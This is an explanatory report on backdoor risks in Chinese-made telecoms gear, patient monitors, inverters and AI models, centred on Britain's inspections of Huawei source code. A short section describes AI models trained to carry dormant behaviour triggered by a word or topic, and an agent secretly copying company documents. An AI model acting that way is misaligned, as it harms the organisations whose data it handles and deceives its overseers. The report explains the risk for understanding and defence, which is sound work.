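# Backdoor concerns about Chinese-made technology in critical networks and AI models

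## What a backdoor is and why the maker's country matters

Huawei, a Chinese company, is the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment. Other Chinese manufacturers sell routers, cameras and power equipment abroad, and Chinese laboratories release AI models that anyone can download. Governments in North America, Europe and elsewhere worry that these products could give their makers, or the Chinese state, hidden access to the networks that use them. A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated Huawei and its smaller competitor ZTE in 2011 and 2012, and several countries have since restricted or banned their equipment.

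Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg (2019), in *Chinese Telecommunication Companies*, a brief from the Berlin research institute MERICS, judged that security agencies were worried mostly because of technical unknowns and the difficulty of detecting illegitimate data flows in time. Little of the concern is based on public discoveries of deliberately planted backdoors, so much of the argument is about what a supplier could do later and who could make it do so.

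### One router, three explanations

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow, whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental. A backdoor is a hidden way into or around a system that someone put there on purpose. A remote access channel is a connection that lets a supplier update, read or control a product after selling it.

Suppose an electricity company buys a router, the box that directs traffic between networks. An examiner inspects its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) and finds that every unit grants full administrator rights to anyone who enters the password "service0417". The customer's manual does not mention this password.

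A programmer may have added the account to test prototypes and forgotten to delete it, which would make it a vulnerability rather than a backdoor. Or the support department may have wanted a way to help customers who had locked themselves out. If the maker had told customers about the account and let them switch it off, it would be an ordinary remote access channel. Because the maker kept it secret, it is a backdoor, even though the motive was good service. Or an intelligence officer may have asked an engineer to add it as a favour. The firmware is identical in all three cases, and anyone who learns the password gets the same control. The cases differ in who wanted the account and why, and the evidence for that is in the company's emails and code history, or in the logs of whoever used it.

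Someone planting a backdoor carefully would avoid a fixed password and could instead leave out a check on the length of incoming messages. An overlong message would then spill into memory it should not reach and could give its sender control. Honest programmers often make the same mistake. When the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee (2019) took evidence on Huawei, the MP Julian Lewis raised "backdoors dressed up to look like vulnerabilities" and asked whether an adversary that had helped to build a system would be more likely to know where they were. Andrew Martin, a professor at Oxford, answered that the designer and constructor is always in a much better position. He had also told Lewis that components come from many suppliers, so a flaw may be outside the control of the management of the company whose brand is on the product.

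### Three risks that call for different remedies

The risk most people have in mind is hidden access that the maker planted. Only the maker and those it told can count on using it, and an inspection might find it. Discovery would badly hurt the maker's sales everywhere, which gives a commercial company some reason to refuse to plant a backdoor.

Flaws that any attacker can use are a separate matter. Criminals and foreign intelligence services look for them in every maker's products, and the maker's nationality gives no protection. The remedy is to find and patch them, and to retire equipment that no longer receives patches.

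A state could order a supplier to misuse a lawful update channel. The product may be secure when sold, with no hidden access, and the supplier could later send a malicious update to a single customer through a connection that customer had agreed to. The 2012 House report raised a related concern that companies managing equipment for network operators could use their authorised access for malicious activity that looked like legitimate assistance. Pieke and colleagues considered this the main issue for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, because its hardware and software are hard to separate and the supplier needs continuing access to maintain them. On this view, what Huawei could change in five years matters more than whether it builds in a backdoor now.

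An operator that blocks updates to keep the supplier out also stops receiving security patches, which leaves it more exposed to other attackers. Inspecting today's firmware can't show whether next year's update will be safe, so a buyer also has to judge the supplier and the government that has power over it.

### What the Chinese texts require

China's legislature adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Critics of Huawei quote Article 7 most often. In the translation used in the US Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the article requires "all organizations and citizens" to help the state's intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep quiet about any of its secrets they learn.

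Other articles strengthen Article 7. Article 10 lets the agencies work both at home and abroad. Article 14 lets them ask organisations and citizens for necessary support, though some English translations say "request" and others "require". Article 17 lets officers temporarily take over an organisation's communications equipment and premises. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be dismissed, warned or detained for up to fifteen days, and prosecuted if the act is a crime. As safeguards, Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and legitimate interests, Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers, and Article 27 gives people a right to report abuses. No article mentions backdoors or equipment makers.

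The second text is a narrower, more concrete set of rules on security vulnerabilities in network products. Three Chinese authorities (the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry) issued the rules on 12 July 2021. They took effect on 1 September 2021, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still lists them as in force. According to the cybersecurity news outlet The Record, Article 7 requires vendors to share vulnerability reports with the industry ministry within two days. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarises the stated aim as ensuring that makers patch flaws promptly and guide their users in taking precautions.

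Sources disagree about who must meet the deadline. According to podcast notes from Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, researchers must report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. The article-by-article summary puts that duty on vendors. The provision on outsiders who find vulnerabilities, as reproduced in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only encourages them to report.

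The objection to the rule is that two days is rarely enough to write, test and distribute a patch, so a Chinese ministry can know of a working way into a product while its users are still exposed. According to Lawfare, this supports stockpiling flaws that the state can then use in attacks. The rule does not require such use. But the objection holds even if nobody plants a backdoor, because a company that reports an accidental flaw in good faith gives the authorities what they would need for an attack.

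### How far the laws compel a company

Huawei answered the argument from Article 7 with a legal opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which it submitted to the FCC in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked outside lawyers about four of the opinion's claims. Zhong Lun argued that no law lets the authorities demand a backdoor and that the law protects a business's legitimate interests. It also argued that the intelligence law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad, and that the authorities may demand help only for clear and specific goals. Huawei added in a letter to British MPs that a company would not be punished for refusing to plant a backdoor (The Register, 2019).

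Huawei has good support on the narrow point. Even Pieke and colleagues, who disagree with the opinion's conclusion, agree that Chinese law does not explicitly require equipment makers to give the state malicious access to their systems, or explicitly authorise the state to order makers to hack their own products. They object that the opinion examines three security laws but omits the State Security Law of 2015, which is broader than any of the three. Article 77 of that law obliges citizens and organisations to give security and military organs "necessary support and assistance".

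The claim about sanctions looks weaker in light of Article 28, though this depends on whether a refusal counts as obstruction, a term the article does not define. Within weeks of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) complained in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law's obligations were "ill-defined and open-ended". The phrase "in accordance with law" in Article 7 is similarly vague. Huawei's side can read it as limiting the duty to what some other statute already allows. The FCC replied that the text is vague exactly where it would have to be specific to support a limited reading, and that Huawei's interpretation cannot bind the Chinese government.

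Huawei relied heavily on a review of the opinion that Clifford Chance, a large London law firm, had written. Clifford Chance told Yang that the opinion "provides a sound analysis", but that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. The review carries a similar disclaimer, according to *Lawfare by proxy*, a critical account from Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China. John Suffolk, Huawei's head of cybersecurity, nonetheless told the Science and Technology Committee that Clifford Chance had validated the advice, and that no Chinese law obliges Huawei to work with the government "on anything whatsoever". His claim went further than the Chinese government's position. Three months earlier, Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, had accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work, and said only that China asks its companies to obey local law when abroad.

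Suffolk also testified that no government had ever asked Huawei to weaken its security, and that the company would rather close than give in to pressure it thought wrong. Both statements may be true, but they are hard to give much weight because Article 7 would require a company that had received such a request to keep it secret.

The more serious disagreement is about what happens in practice. Yang found no public example of a company resisting a demand from Beijing for data, other than by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm said that China gives companies no way to sue over such a demand. Zhong Lun answered that such cases are rare, so the lack of a precedent is normal. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, thought the question of territorial reach was a "red herring", since a company that refuses the state will suffer for it regardless of the statute. If he is right, neither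 a better legal opinion nor a clearer law would help Huawei much.

The FCC took roughly this line when it barred rural and other networks from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. It held that even a benign reading of the intelligence law left too much risk, and pointed to other forms of leverage: state-backed finance, the founder's past army service, and an ownership structure in which a trade union body holds about 99 per cent of the shares. Huawei disputed much of this and noted that every company operating in China, including foreign ones, must have an internal Communist Party committee. The FCC replied that the location of a company's headquarters still matters, because Google could close its Chinese search engine when Beijing pressed it to censor results, while a company based in China probably could not leave. Because the FCC was deciding whom to subsidise, it did not have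 to show that Huawei had spied for anyone. It said that classified material also supported its decision, but outsiders cannot check this.

Huawei's best counter-argument is that other states claim similar powers. Its chairman, Guo Ping, pointed to the American CLOUD Act. South China Morning Post's *Which is the bigger security risk?* reports that the act lets the United States reach data across borders. The comparison is partly fair, but the act covers data a company holds, not changes to equipment it has sold. Critics also stress that companies can challenge US demands in court. Microsoft fought a demand for data stored in Dublin and won on appeal, after which the United States publicly changed its law. Pieke and colleagues found no independent body in China where a company could challenge an undue request.

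These legal risks can also affect products from non-Chinese brands. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese security laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief, notes that several of the laws apply to situations outside China's borders. An American router with a development team in Shanghai carries some of the same legal risk as a Chinese one. The statutes seem to give the state a broad claim on companies but no explicit power to order backdoors. The maker's country probably matters mainly because a company in China could do little to resist the state's demands.

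### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Supporters of restrictions often cite two Chinese hacking campaigns. TSA (2024) announced that a state-sponsored group, which US agencies call Volt Typhoon, had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), assessed that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. The group got in largely through flaws in firewalls, routers and other internet-facing equipment from American companies including Fortinet, Cisco, Citrix, Ivanti and Netgear. Once inside, it used the administrators' own tools, which made it hard to notice. The recommendations in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* begin with patching such equipment and end with planning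 to retire products that their makers no longer support. In Salt Typhoon, a separate espionage campaign that came to light in 2024, hackers broke into American telephone companies and stole call records. They used stolen passwords and known flaws in equipment from American makers, especially Cisco.

Neither campaign needed a Chinese supplier, so a ban on Huawei would not have kept either group out. The campaigns are good evidence of intent, because a state that goes to this trouble to get into American water utilities would presumably also value access through a supplier. They are also evidence that the state can get in without a supplier's help.

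### AI models, and why nobody can read them

People now have the same worries about AI models. A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

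The weights start as random values, which training then adjusts. A program has the model predict the next piece of text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made it less wrong. After a very large number of these steps, on an enormous quantity of text, the model writes fluently. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it polite or good at programming. The developers choose the examples and write the training program, but they do not write the weights or the resulting behaviour by hand.

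Customers can get a model in two ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider receives every question and can change the model at any time without telling anyone. This is close to a remote access channel, and the arguments about Chinese law apply to it almost unchanged. An open-weight model has weights that users can download and run on their own computers, with no connection to the maker. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies, publish many models this way. Running one locally keeps the supplier from accessing data or controlling updates, but it does not remove behaviour that someone trained into the weights, which could stay dormant until a particular word or topic triggers it.

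The harm such behaviour could do depends on what the model can access. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an AI agent can also run commands, edit files and send messages, often with the permissions of the employee who started it. A hidden instruction could make an agent copy documents out of a company during an ordinary task.

An examiner of the router could at least read its source code, which programmers write for other programmers as well as for machines. Somewhere in that code is a line that, in effect, grants administrator rights to anyone who enters the password "service0417". Finding it among millions of lines may take years, and the examiner also needs proof that the device runs the code under review, as British officials found when Huawei opened its code to them. But a competent reader who reaches the line will understand it.

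A model's weights contain no line of code that an examiner could identify as a backdoor. Each behaviour is spread across many weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours, so a single weight has no meaning on its own. Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one per second would take more than two thousand years and reveal nothing about what the model does. A tendency to leak files when a certain company's name appears would be stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Examiners can test how a model behaves, or look for statistical traces of tampering in its weights and internal activity, but they can't read through it as they would a program.

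## How Britain inspected Huawei's source code

Britain spent a decade trying to manage these risks by inspecting Huawei's code. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its engineers examined the Huawei products that British telephone and broadband companies used. The HCSEC Oversight Board, which supervised the work, began reporting on it yearly with *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), considered the fifth report the most detailed criticism of Huawei's product security that any government had published.

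### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, within a yearly budget that the company and the centre agreed. Many of the centre's rules dealt with the conflict of interest this created for its inspectors. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, decided which products mattered for national security. (From here on, NCSC means this British body, not the American counterintelligence centre with the same initials.) Permanent staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services must hold. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually took about six months. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018.

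The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei's British subsidiary, the centre, government departments, BT and Vodafone. GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement, but all the members, including Huawei's executives, agreed to the reports of 2018 to 2021, which criticised the company. They also stated that none of the reports needed a confidential annex.

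The government also paid for a yearly audit by the accountants Ernst & Young, who found no major concerns about the centre's independence. The audit covered money, hiring and the flow of information, not the technical work. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the auditors found three cases in which Huawei had received a report of a flaw before the NCSC or the operators did. The centre had rated all three flaws as low-impact, and it changed its software so that this could not happen again.

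### How an inspection worked

The NCSC, the operators and the centre together chose which products to evaluate, based on risk, and aimed to cover every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, 42 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, when the pandemic kept many staff out of the building. Each year it also examined a few operators' networks as a whole, with their Huawei products working together.

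For each product, the centre asked Huawei for the hardware, due within 12 weeks, and the source code, due within 30 days. Huawei had approved the building as secure enough to hold all its source code, so in principle the engineers could see everything relevant to Britain.

Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The engineers in Banbury then tried to compile the source code themselves and compare their binary with the one Huawei had released to operators. If the two matched, apart from differences the engineers could explain, they had shown binary equivalence.

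Analysts then searched for flaws. Forty people cannot read all the code in a mobile network, so the centre developed tools that scanned all of it. Analysts also examined compiled binaries directly and ran security tests on working copies of the operators' networks.

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw simultaneously to the NCSC, which assessed the national risk; to the affected operators, which protected their networks; and to Huawei's headquarters in China, which prepared a fix. But if a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had dealt with it, as it did in 2019. China's 2021 rules on vulnerability reporting make that option more important, because Huawei would apparently have to pass anything it learned from the centre to a Chinese ministry within two days.

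The centre's last job was to check Huawei's fixes. In 2019 it found critical flaws in fixed access products, which connect homes and offices to the network. The faulty code handled messages from users, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to contain the risk. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but the patch added a command that switched off the product's backup protections.

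An outsider who didn't know that command's history could easily mistake it for a backdoor, because it could disarm the equipment and came in an update from the maker. The NCSC attributed it to poor repair procedures and "a complete lack of security awareness". That is probably right, but it is a judgement about people's motives, which no one could have determined from the code alone.

### Why an inspection proves little without a match

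Suppose the maker of the router with the hidden "service0417" account had sent Banbury source code without the account, but had compiled the released binary from code that contained it. The engineers could have read every line they were sent, found nothing wrong, and cleared code that differed from what customers were running. This could happen without any deceit, for example if the build system picked up an old file by mistake.

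Binary equivalence closes this gap, but the centre needed years to achieve it for even a few products. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the code, and finished sending the missing parts during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one.

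The engineers then found a more basic problem. Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own products. The NCSC and the centre asked the company to analyse four products from different parts of its range, and all four had the problem. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes mundane causes. The virtual machines Huawei used to compile its software still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support and could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number had different contents.

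By mid-2018 the centre had matched source code to software for one product, a broadband head end, but no British operator could deploy the matching version because it depended on other software that did not fit their networks. As far as the board's reports show, the centre did not link the code it read to any software running in a British network in its first eight years. It verified eight product builds in 2019, and the board reported eight again for 2020. Huawei promised to make every network product it sold in Britain verifiable from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was producing the matches as a special project for Britain instead of changing how it built software.

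Even a perfect match would show only that the engineers had read the right code. The board said explicitly that a match gives no assurance that the code is secure or well written.

### What the engineers found

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were serious, and they included familiar mistakes such as weak cryptography, default passwords and missing checks on the length of messages. The number rose significantly in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing effectiveness and to a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

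The engineers compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. Huawei meant the later version to include its improvements. The engineers looked at OpenSSL, a free and widely used library that encrypts network connections. Because OpenSSL handles data from strangers, a product should contain a current copy that its makers can patch quickly. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. If researchers published a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy.

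The later version was much tidier, with six full copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones, but it appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. An attacker could have looked for these flaws without secret knowledge or help from Huawei.

The engineers also counted how the software copied data in memory. The C programming language has old functions that copy whatever they receive, whether or not it fits in the space available. Safer versions ask the programmer to state the size of that space and refuse a copy that is too big. Huawei's own rules required the safer versions. The centre counted both kinds on a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources:

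| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of data (like memcpy) | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copying text (like strcpy) | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Composing text (like sprintf) | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

This one board had about 1,200 unsafe calls. An unsafe call is not a vulnerability if the programmer checked the length somewhere else, but a single forgotten check could let an attacker in.

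Some of the source code was also misleading. In C, a programmer can redefine a function's name so that the compiler substitutes something else. Huawei's developers had done this with a function that had "SAFE" in its name. It accepted the size of the destination, ignored it and called the ordinary unsafe function. The calls therefore looked safe in the source but were unsafe in the compiled product. The NCSC concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The motive was probably mundane, such as getting old code past an internal check, but a saboteur could have used the same trick.

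Many products also ran on another company's old operating system, in which all programs share one memory space, so a flaw in any one program could expose all the others. Mainstream support for the operating system was due to end in 2020, well before Huawei planned to retire the products. Huawei bought extended support, then agreed with the operators to replace the affected circuit boards or move them to its own operating system. In 2019, the NCSC looked at Huawei's plans for maintaining that system and found them unsustainable as well.

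### "Limited assurance"

The board advised the government's National Security Adviser on whether these arrangements kept the risk under control. It gave assurance in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), and again in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Those assurances look generous in hindsight, since the centre had not yet matched a single product and Huawei had been sending it incomplete code.

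In 2018 the board changed its advice to "only limited assurance", because it could not trace the code in Banbury to the software in the networks and because the operating system was ageing. In 2019 it also cited the wider engineering failures, and said it could give only limited assurance that all the risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term". It repeated this in 2020.

The board's concern in 2019 was whether anyone could keep managing the risk as Huawei brought out new products. It said that it was not commenting on how secure British networks were at the time, and that they were no more vulnerable than the year before. The operators' network designs made many of the flaws hard to reach, and to the NCSC's knowledge nobody had exploited the 2019 flaws in Britain. Even the limited assurance the board gave depended on the centre's detailed knowledge of flaws in the older products.

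The NCSC wrote in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". It blamed a lack of basic engineering competence, and added that a range of attackers could exploit them. Skadden argued that the findings still strengthened the American case against Huawei. The findings do strengthen the case that the equipment was risky to run, but they add little to the argument about Beijing's power over the company. IT World Canada noted that the board had not addressed that argument.

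### Huawei's answer

Within days of the 2019 report, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed it confirmed that the company's equipment has no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). He presented Huawei's willingness to open its source code as proof of good faith and quoted the NCSC's head, Ciaran Martin, who had called the British regime "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" that Huawei faced anywhere.

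Huawei did open itself to scrutiny. It paid for a team of security-cleared engineers to look for faults in its products and let its own directors sign reports that embarrassed it. But the claim about backdoors went well beyond the report. None of the board's conclusions concerns backdoors, and the NCSC's view on state interference covered only the defects the centre had found.

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to fix it. The NCSC described this as "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The board had reason to be sceptical, because Huawei had made similar promises in 2012 without any improvement the board could see, and in 2016 had rejected the centre's findings on its build process. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei met expectations in fixing every vulnerability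 the centre reported in 2020, but the board still saw "no overall improvement" that year towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

### Could the centre have found a backdoor?

Huawei's supporters can reasonably cite the inspections as evidence against widespread, careless tampering. Years of privileged access turned up hundreds of ordinary flaws and no publicly reported backdoor. The engineers were skilled, had security clearance and answered to an intelligence agency that had strong reason to look for backdoors. They kept finding default passwords, so they would probably also have found crude backdoors, such as secret accounts with fixed passwords, if Huawei had routinely shipped them.

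It is much weaker evidence against a single well-hidden backdoor. For most of the period Huawei chose which code to send, and the centre could not show that the code matched the product. The centre also examined only products used in Britain. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators, and it had no evidence that customers elsewhere ran the same software. A backdoor disguised as a programming mistake might also have been found, reported and patched without anyone learning that it was deliberate.

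Poor code made a backdoor harder to find. The board wrote that the misleading function names made a code auditor's job "exceptionally hard", which partly supports the argument critics sometimes make that code this bad could not have revealed a backdoor at all. But the engineers also examined binaries, tested running equipment and traced individual flaws to their causes, and they noticed the command that disabled the backup protections. The bigger difficulty was telling whether a flaw was deliberate, since several hundred issues were reported in a year and a planted flaw would have been one among many.

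The code's poor quality also gave an intelligence service less reason to plant a backdoor. A service that wanted access could have looked for accidental flaws, as the centre did, and would have risked much less if someone discovered them.

### The order to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government limited Huawei's role in new networks instead of ending it, and relied on the centre's inspections as one of the safeguards. On 14 July it ordered carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. IT World Canada reported that carriers were also barred from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020.

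The stated reason was American sanctions. In May 2019, the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of organisations subject to export restrictions. Huawei began replacing American components in its products, and late that year the centre started examining the redesigned versions. It found that reaching the same confidence would take more effort and more hardware expertise, which might limit how many products it could cover. Then, in May 2020, the United States tightened a rule that extends its export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, including chips. The NCSC feared that the change would leave it and the centre unable to give sufficient assurance about some products, and advised operators to stop buying them.

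The July order therefore followed from the reduced prospect of inspecting Huawei's next products, not from the discovery of a backdoor or any other published discovery in the code that year. The board, which had no part in the decision, reported that the underlying problems in 2020 were similar to those of earlier years. The sanctions also interfered with inspection of Huawei's existing products. The centre had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the American list. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still indirectly owned.

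The order gave operators almost seven and a half years to comply. In October 2026 they had a little under 15 months left, but it is unclear how much Huawei 5G equipment they had removed by then. The board's 2021 report gives no figure and covers work only up to December 2020. The closest guide to the pace is the programme to deal with the old operating system. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and a further 35 per cent during 2020, while another 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life. That was quick for a national network in a pandemic, but some of those boards needed only new software, whereas an operator leaving Huawei has to install another supplier's equipment.

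## Examining devices, their components and their network traffic

Huawei gave British engineers its source code and answers to their questions. A hospital or bus company usually gets neither, so it has to learn what it can from the finished product. An examiner can open the device and list its parts, extract and analyse its firmware, and record its network traffic. The examiner can also compare a suspicious-looking chip with a sample known to be good.

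### What an examiner can learn without the maker's help

Suppose a laboratory has to examine the router with the hidden "service0417" account without the manufacturer's help. The examiner opens the case, reads the markings on the chips and checks the list of parts against the product's documents. This makes it fairly easy to spot a cellular modem, which can carry data around the firewall on the customer's wired network. But many chips combine several functions, so a listed part may include an undocumented radio. Finding a radio shows that the device could use it to communicate, but is little evidence of whether it does or why the radio is there. Checking the parts also wouldn't reveal the hidden account, which needs no hardware of its own.

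The examiner needs the firmware to find the account. Some manufacturers offer it for download. Otherwise, the examiner can read it through a debugging connection on the circuit board, or unsolder the memory chip and put it in a reader. A decompiler then turns the machine instructions into something like source code, without the original comments or most of the names. A search for readable text might find a fixed password or internet address within minutes, but a missing length check could take weeks to find. Encryption can block the work altogether. A modem also runs its own firmware, which the examiner has to extract separately.

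AI models have made this work faster for both security researchers and attackers. Jakkaru, a German security firm, used Google's Gemini Pro to analyse the firmware of a small solar inverter from the Chinese manufacturer AP Systems. Jakkaru's managing director, Marlon Starkloff, estimated that compromising the device would have taken about three days without AI and took one hour with it, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026).

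Recording a device's network traffic shows what it does when it runs. The examiner places a computer between the device and the internet and notes which addresses the device contacts, when, and how much it sends. Encryption hides the content of the messages but usually not their destination. If the device sends nothing until a server responds, the examiner can set up a fake server. A recording won't capture a function that waits for a particular date or command. It also won't capture data sent over a radio the examiner isn't monitoring, which is one reason to test in a place with no mobile signal.

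Comparing chips is the most laborious step. Technicians grind a chip away layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and use software to compare the images with the design files or with a trusted chip. Puschner et al. (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four chips of different generations after colleagues had secretly made 40 changes to the design files. The comparison found 37 of the changes, and the three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest structures. The method destroys the chip, so the result applies to other chips only if the factory made them all alike. It also requires trusted design files or a trusted chip, because if a factory altered every chip it made, any two of them would match.

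These steps cover only one unit at one time, and a later update could still add the hidden account. An examiner can at least check whether the router accepts only updates digitally signed by the maker, which shows who could send one, and whether the owner can refuse them.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure and other vital signs. Contec is based in China and sells to hospitals and clinics in the United States and the European Union. After an outside researcher reported a flaw, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tested whether Contec had fixed it and examined odd network traffic that a researcher had supplied. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes what CISA found in all three firmware versions it analysed.

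One function switches on the monitor's network port, even if the hospital has disabled it, and connects to a shared folder at a fixed internet address. If the folder contains a file called "monitor", the device copies the folder's entire contents over its own programs. It does not check where the files came from and keeps no record of what it overwrites. Anyone who controlled that address could take over the monitor and change the readings. Public records list the address under a university that has no apparent connection with Contec.

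CISA then built a simulated network with a computer at the fixed address, attached sensors to the monitor and entered a fake patient. On startup, the monitor connected to the computer and immediately began sending it the patient's data through a port normally used for printers. Outside the simulation, the team saw the monitor try to reach the university's address but never saw it succeed.

CISA considered it very unlikely that the function was an update mechanism. Update software normally verifies new files and tracks versions, and this function did neither. It also used a numerical address, whereas makers normally use a domain name. Registering a domain would have linked the server to someone, and CISA thought the lack of such a link would give a backdoor's owner some deniability.

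Claroty, a security company, disagreed. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* describes how the company's researchers bought a monitor, unsoldered the memory chip and analysed the firmware. They found the same function in the firmware and the same address in Contec's manuals. In the manuals, Contec tells hospitals to assign this address to their own central monitoring computer, on their internal network. Companies that resell the monitor under other names give the same instruction.

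In Claroty's view, Contec had chosen a poor default address. Network standards reserve certain addresses for private use, but Contec used a public one that belonged to someone else. If a hospital follows the manual, the monitor sends its data to a computer inside the hospital; otherwise, it may try to send the data over the internet to whoever holds that public address.

The two teams also differed at first on what starts the update. Claroty could trigger it only by pressing a button while the monitor was starting up, and so thought an attacker would have to be near the device. CISA's fact sheet had described an automated connection, but its revised advisory of February 2025, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, says the function runs when someone chooses to update the device from the user menu. The advisory also lists Claroty's button as the trigger for a second, similar function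 in another program. The leak of patient data needs no button press, because in its default configuration the monitor starts sending the data when staff connect a patient.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a backdoor. The FDA, the US medical regulator, defines one in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) as hidden functionality that users are not told about and that can let outsiders get past security controls. This definition doesn't require any intent to harm. If a backdoor has to be hidden on purpose, Claroty has the better case, because a spy would be unlikely to print the server's address in the manual, and Claroty found no file server running there. CISA's point about deniability is also much weaker because the maker itself published the address.

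Contec's repairs also fit this reading. A version from December 2024 no longer switched on the network port at startup, but it kept the update function, which switches on the port when it runs. One would expect a company that saw the function as an ordinary feature to keep it, though a company with something to protect might also do so.

Patients were at risk either way. Claroty had shown at a conference in 2022 that it could impersonate the address, run its own code on the monitor and fake a patient's vital signs. Neither agency knew of any actual attack. In July 2025 Contec released a patch that removes networking from the monitor.

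### Radios in Chinese solar inverters

An inverter converts the current from solar panels or batteries into the kind the grid uses. Most of the world's inverters come from China, and most modern ones connect to the internet so that the maker can update and service them. In May 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that American experts had taken some Chinese inverters apart and found "rogue communication devices" that the product documents did not list. One of the two people said experts had also found similar devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

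The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*). His criticism was fair, because a parts list can reveal an undocumented radio, but others can't check the claim without knowing the model.

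The US Department of Energy told Reuters at the time that such functions "may not have malicious intent" and that makers often documented their products poorly. Its national laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. Groom, a Reuters reporter who saw the resulting January 2026 report, wrote that two inverters differed from their official documents and that the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) gives a likely reason for such mismatches. Documents often list only the communication features the maker has activated, so a chip's unused radio goes unmentioned.

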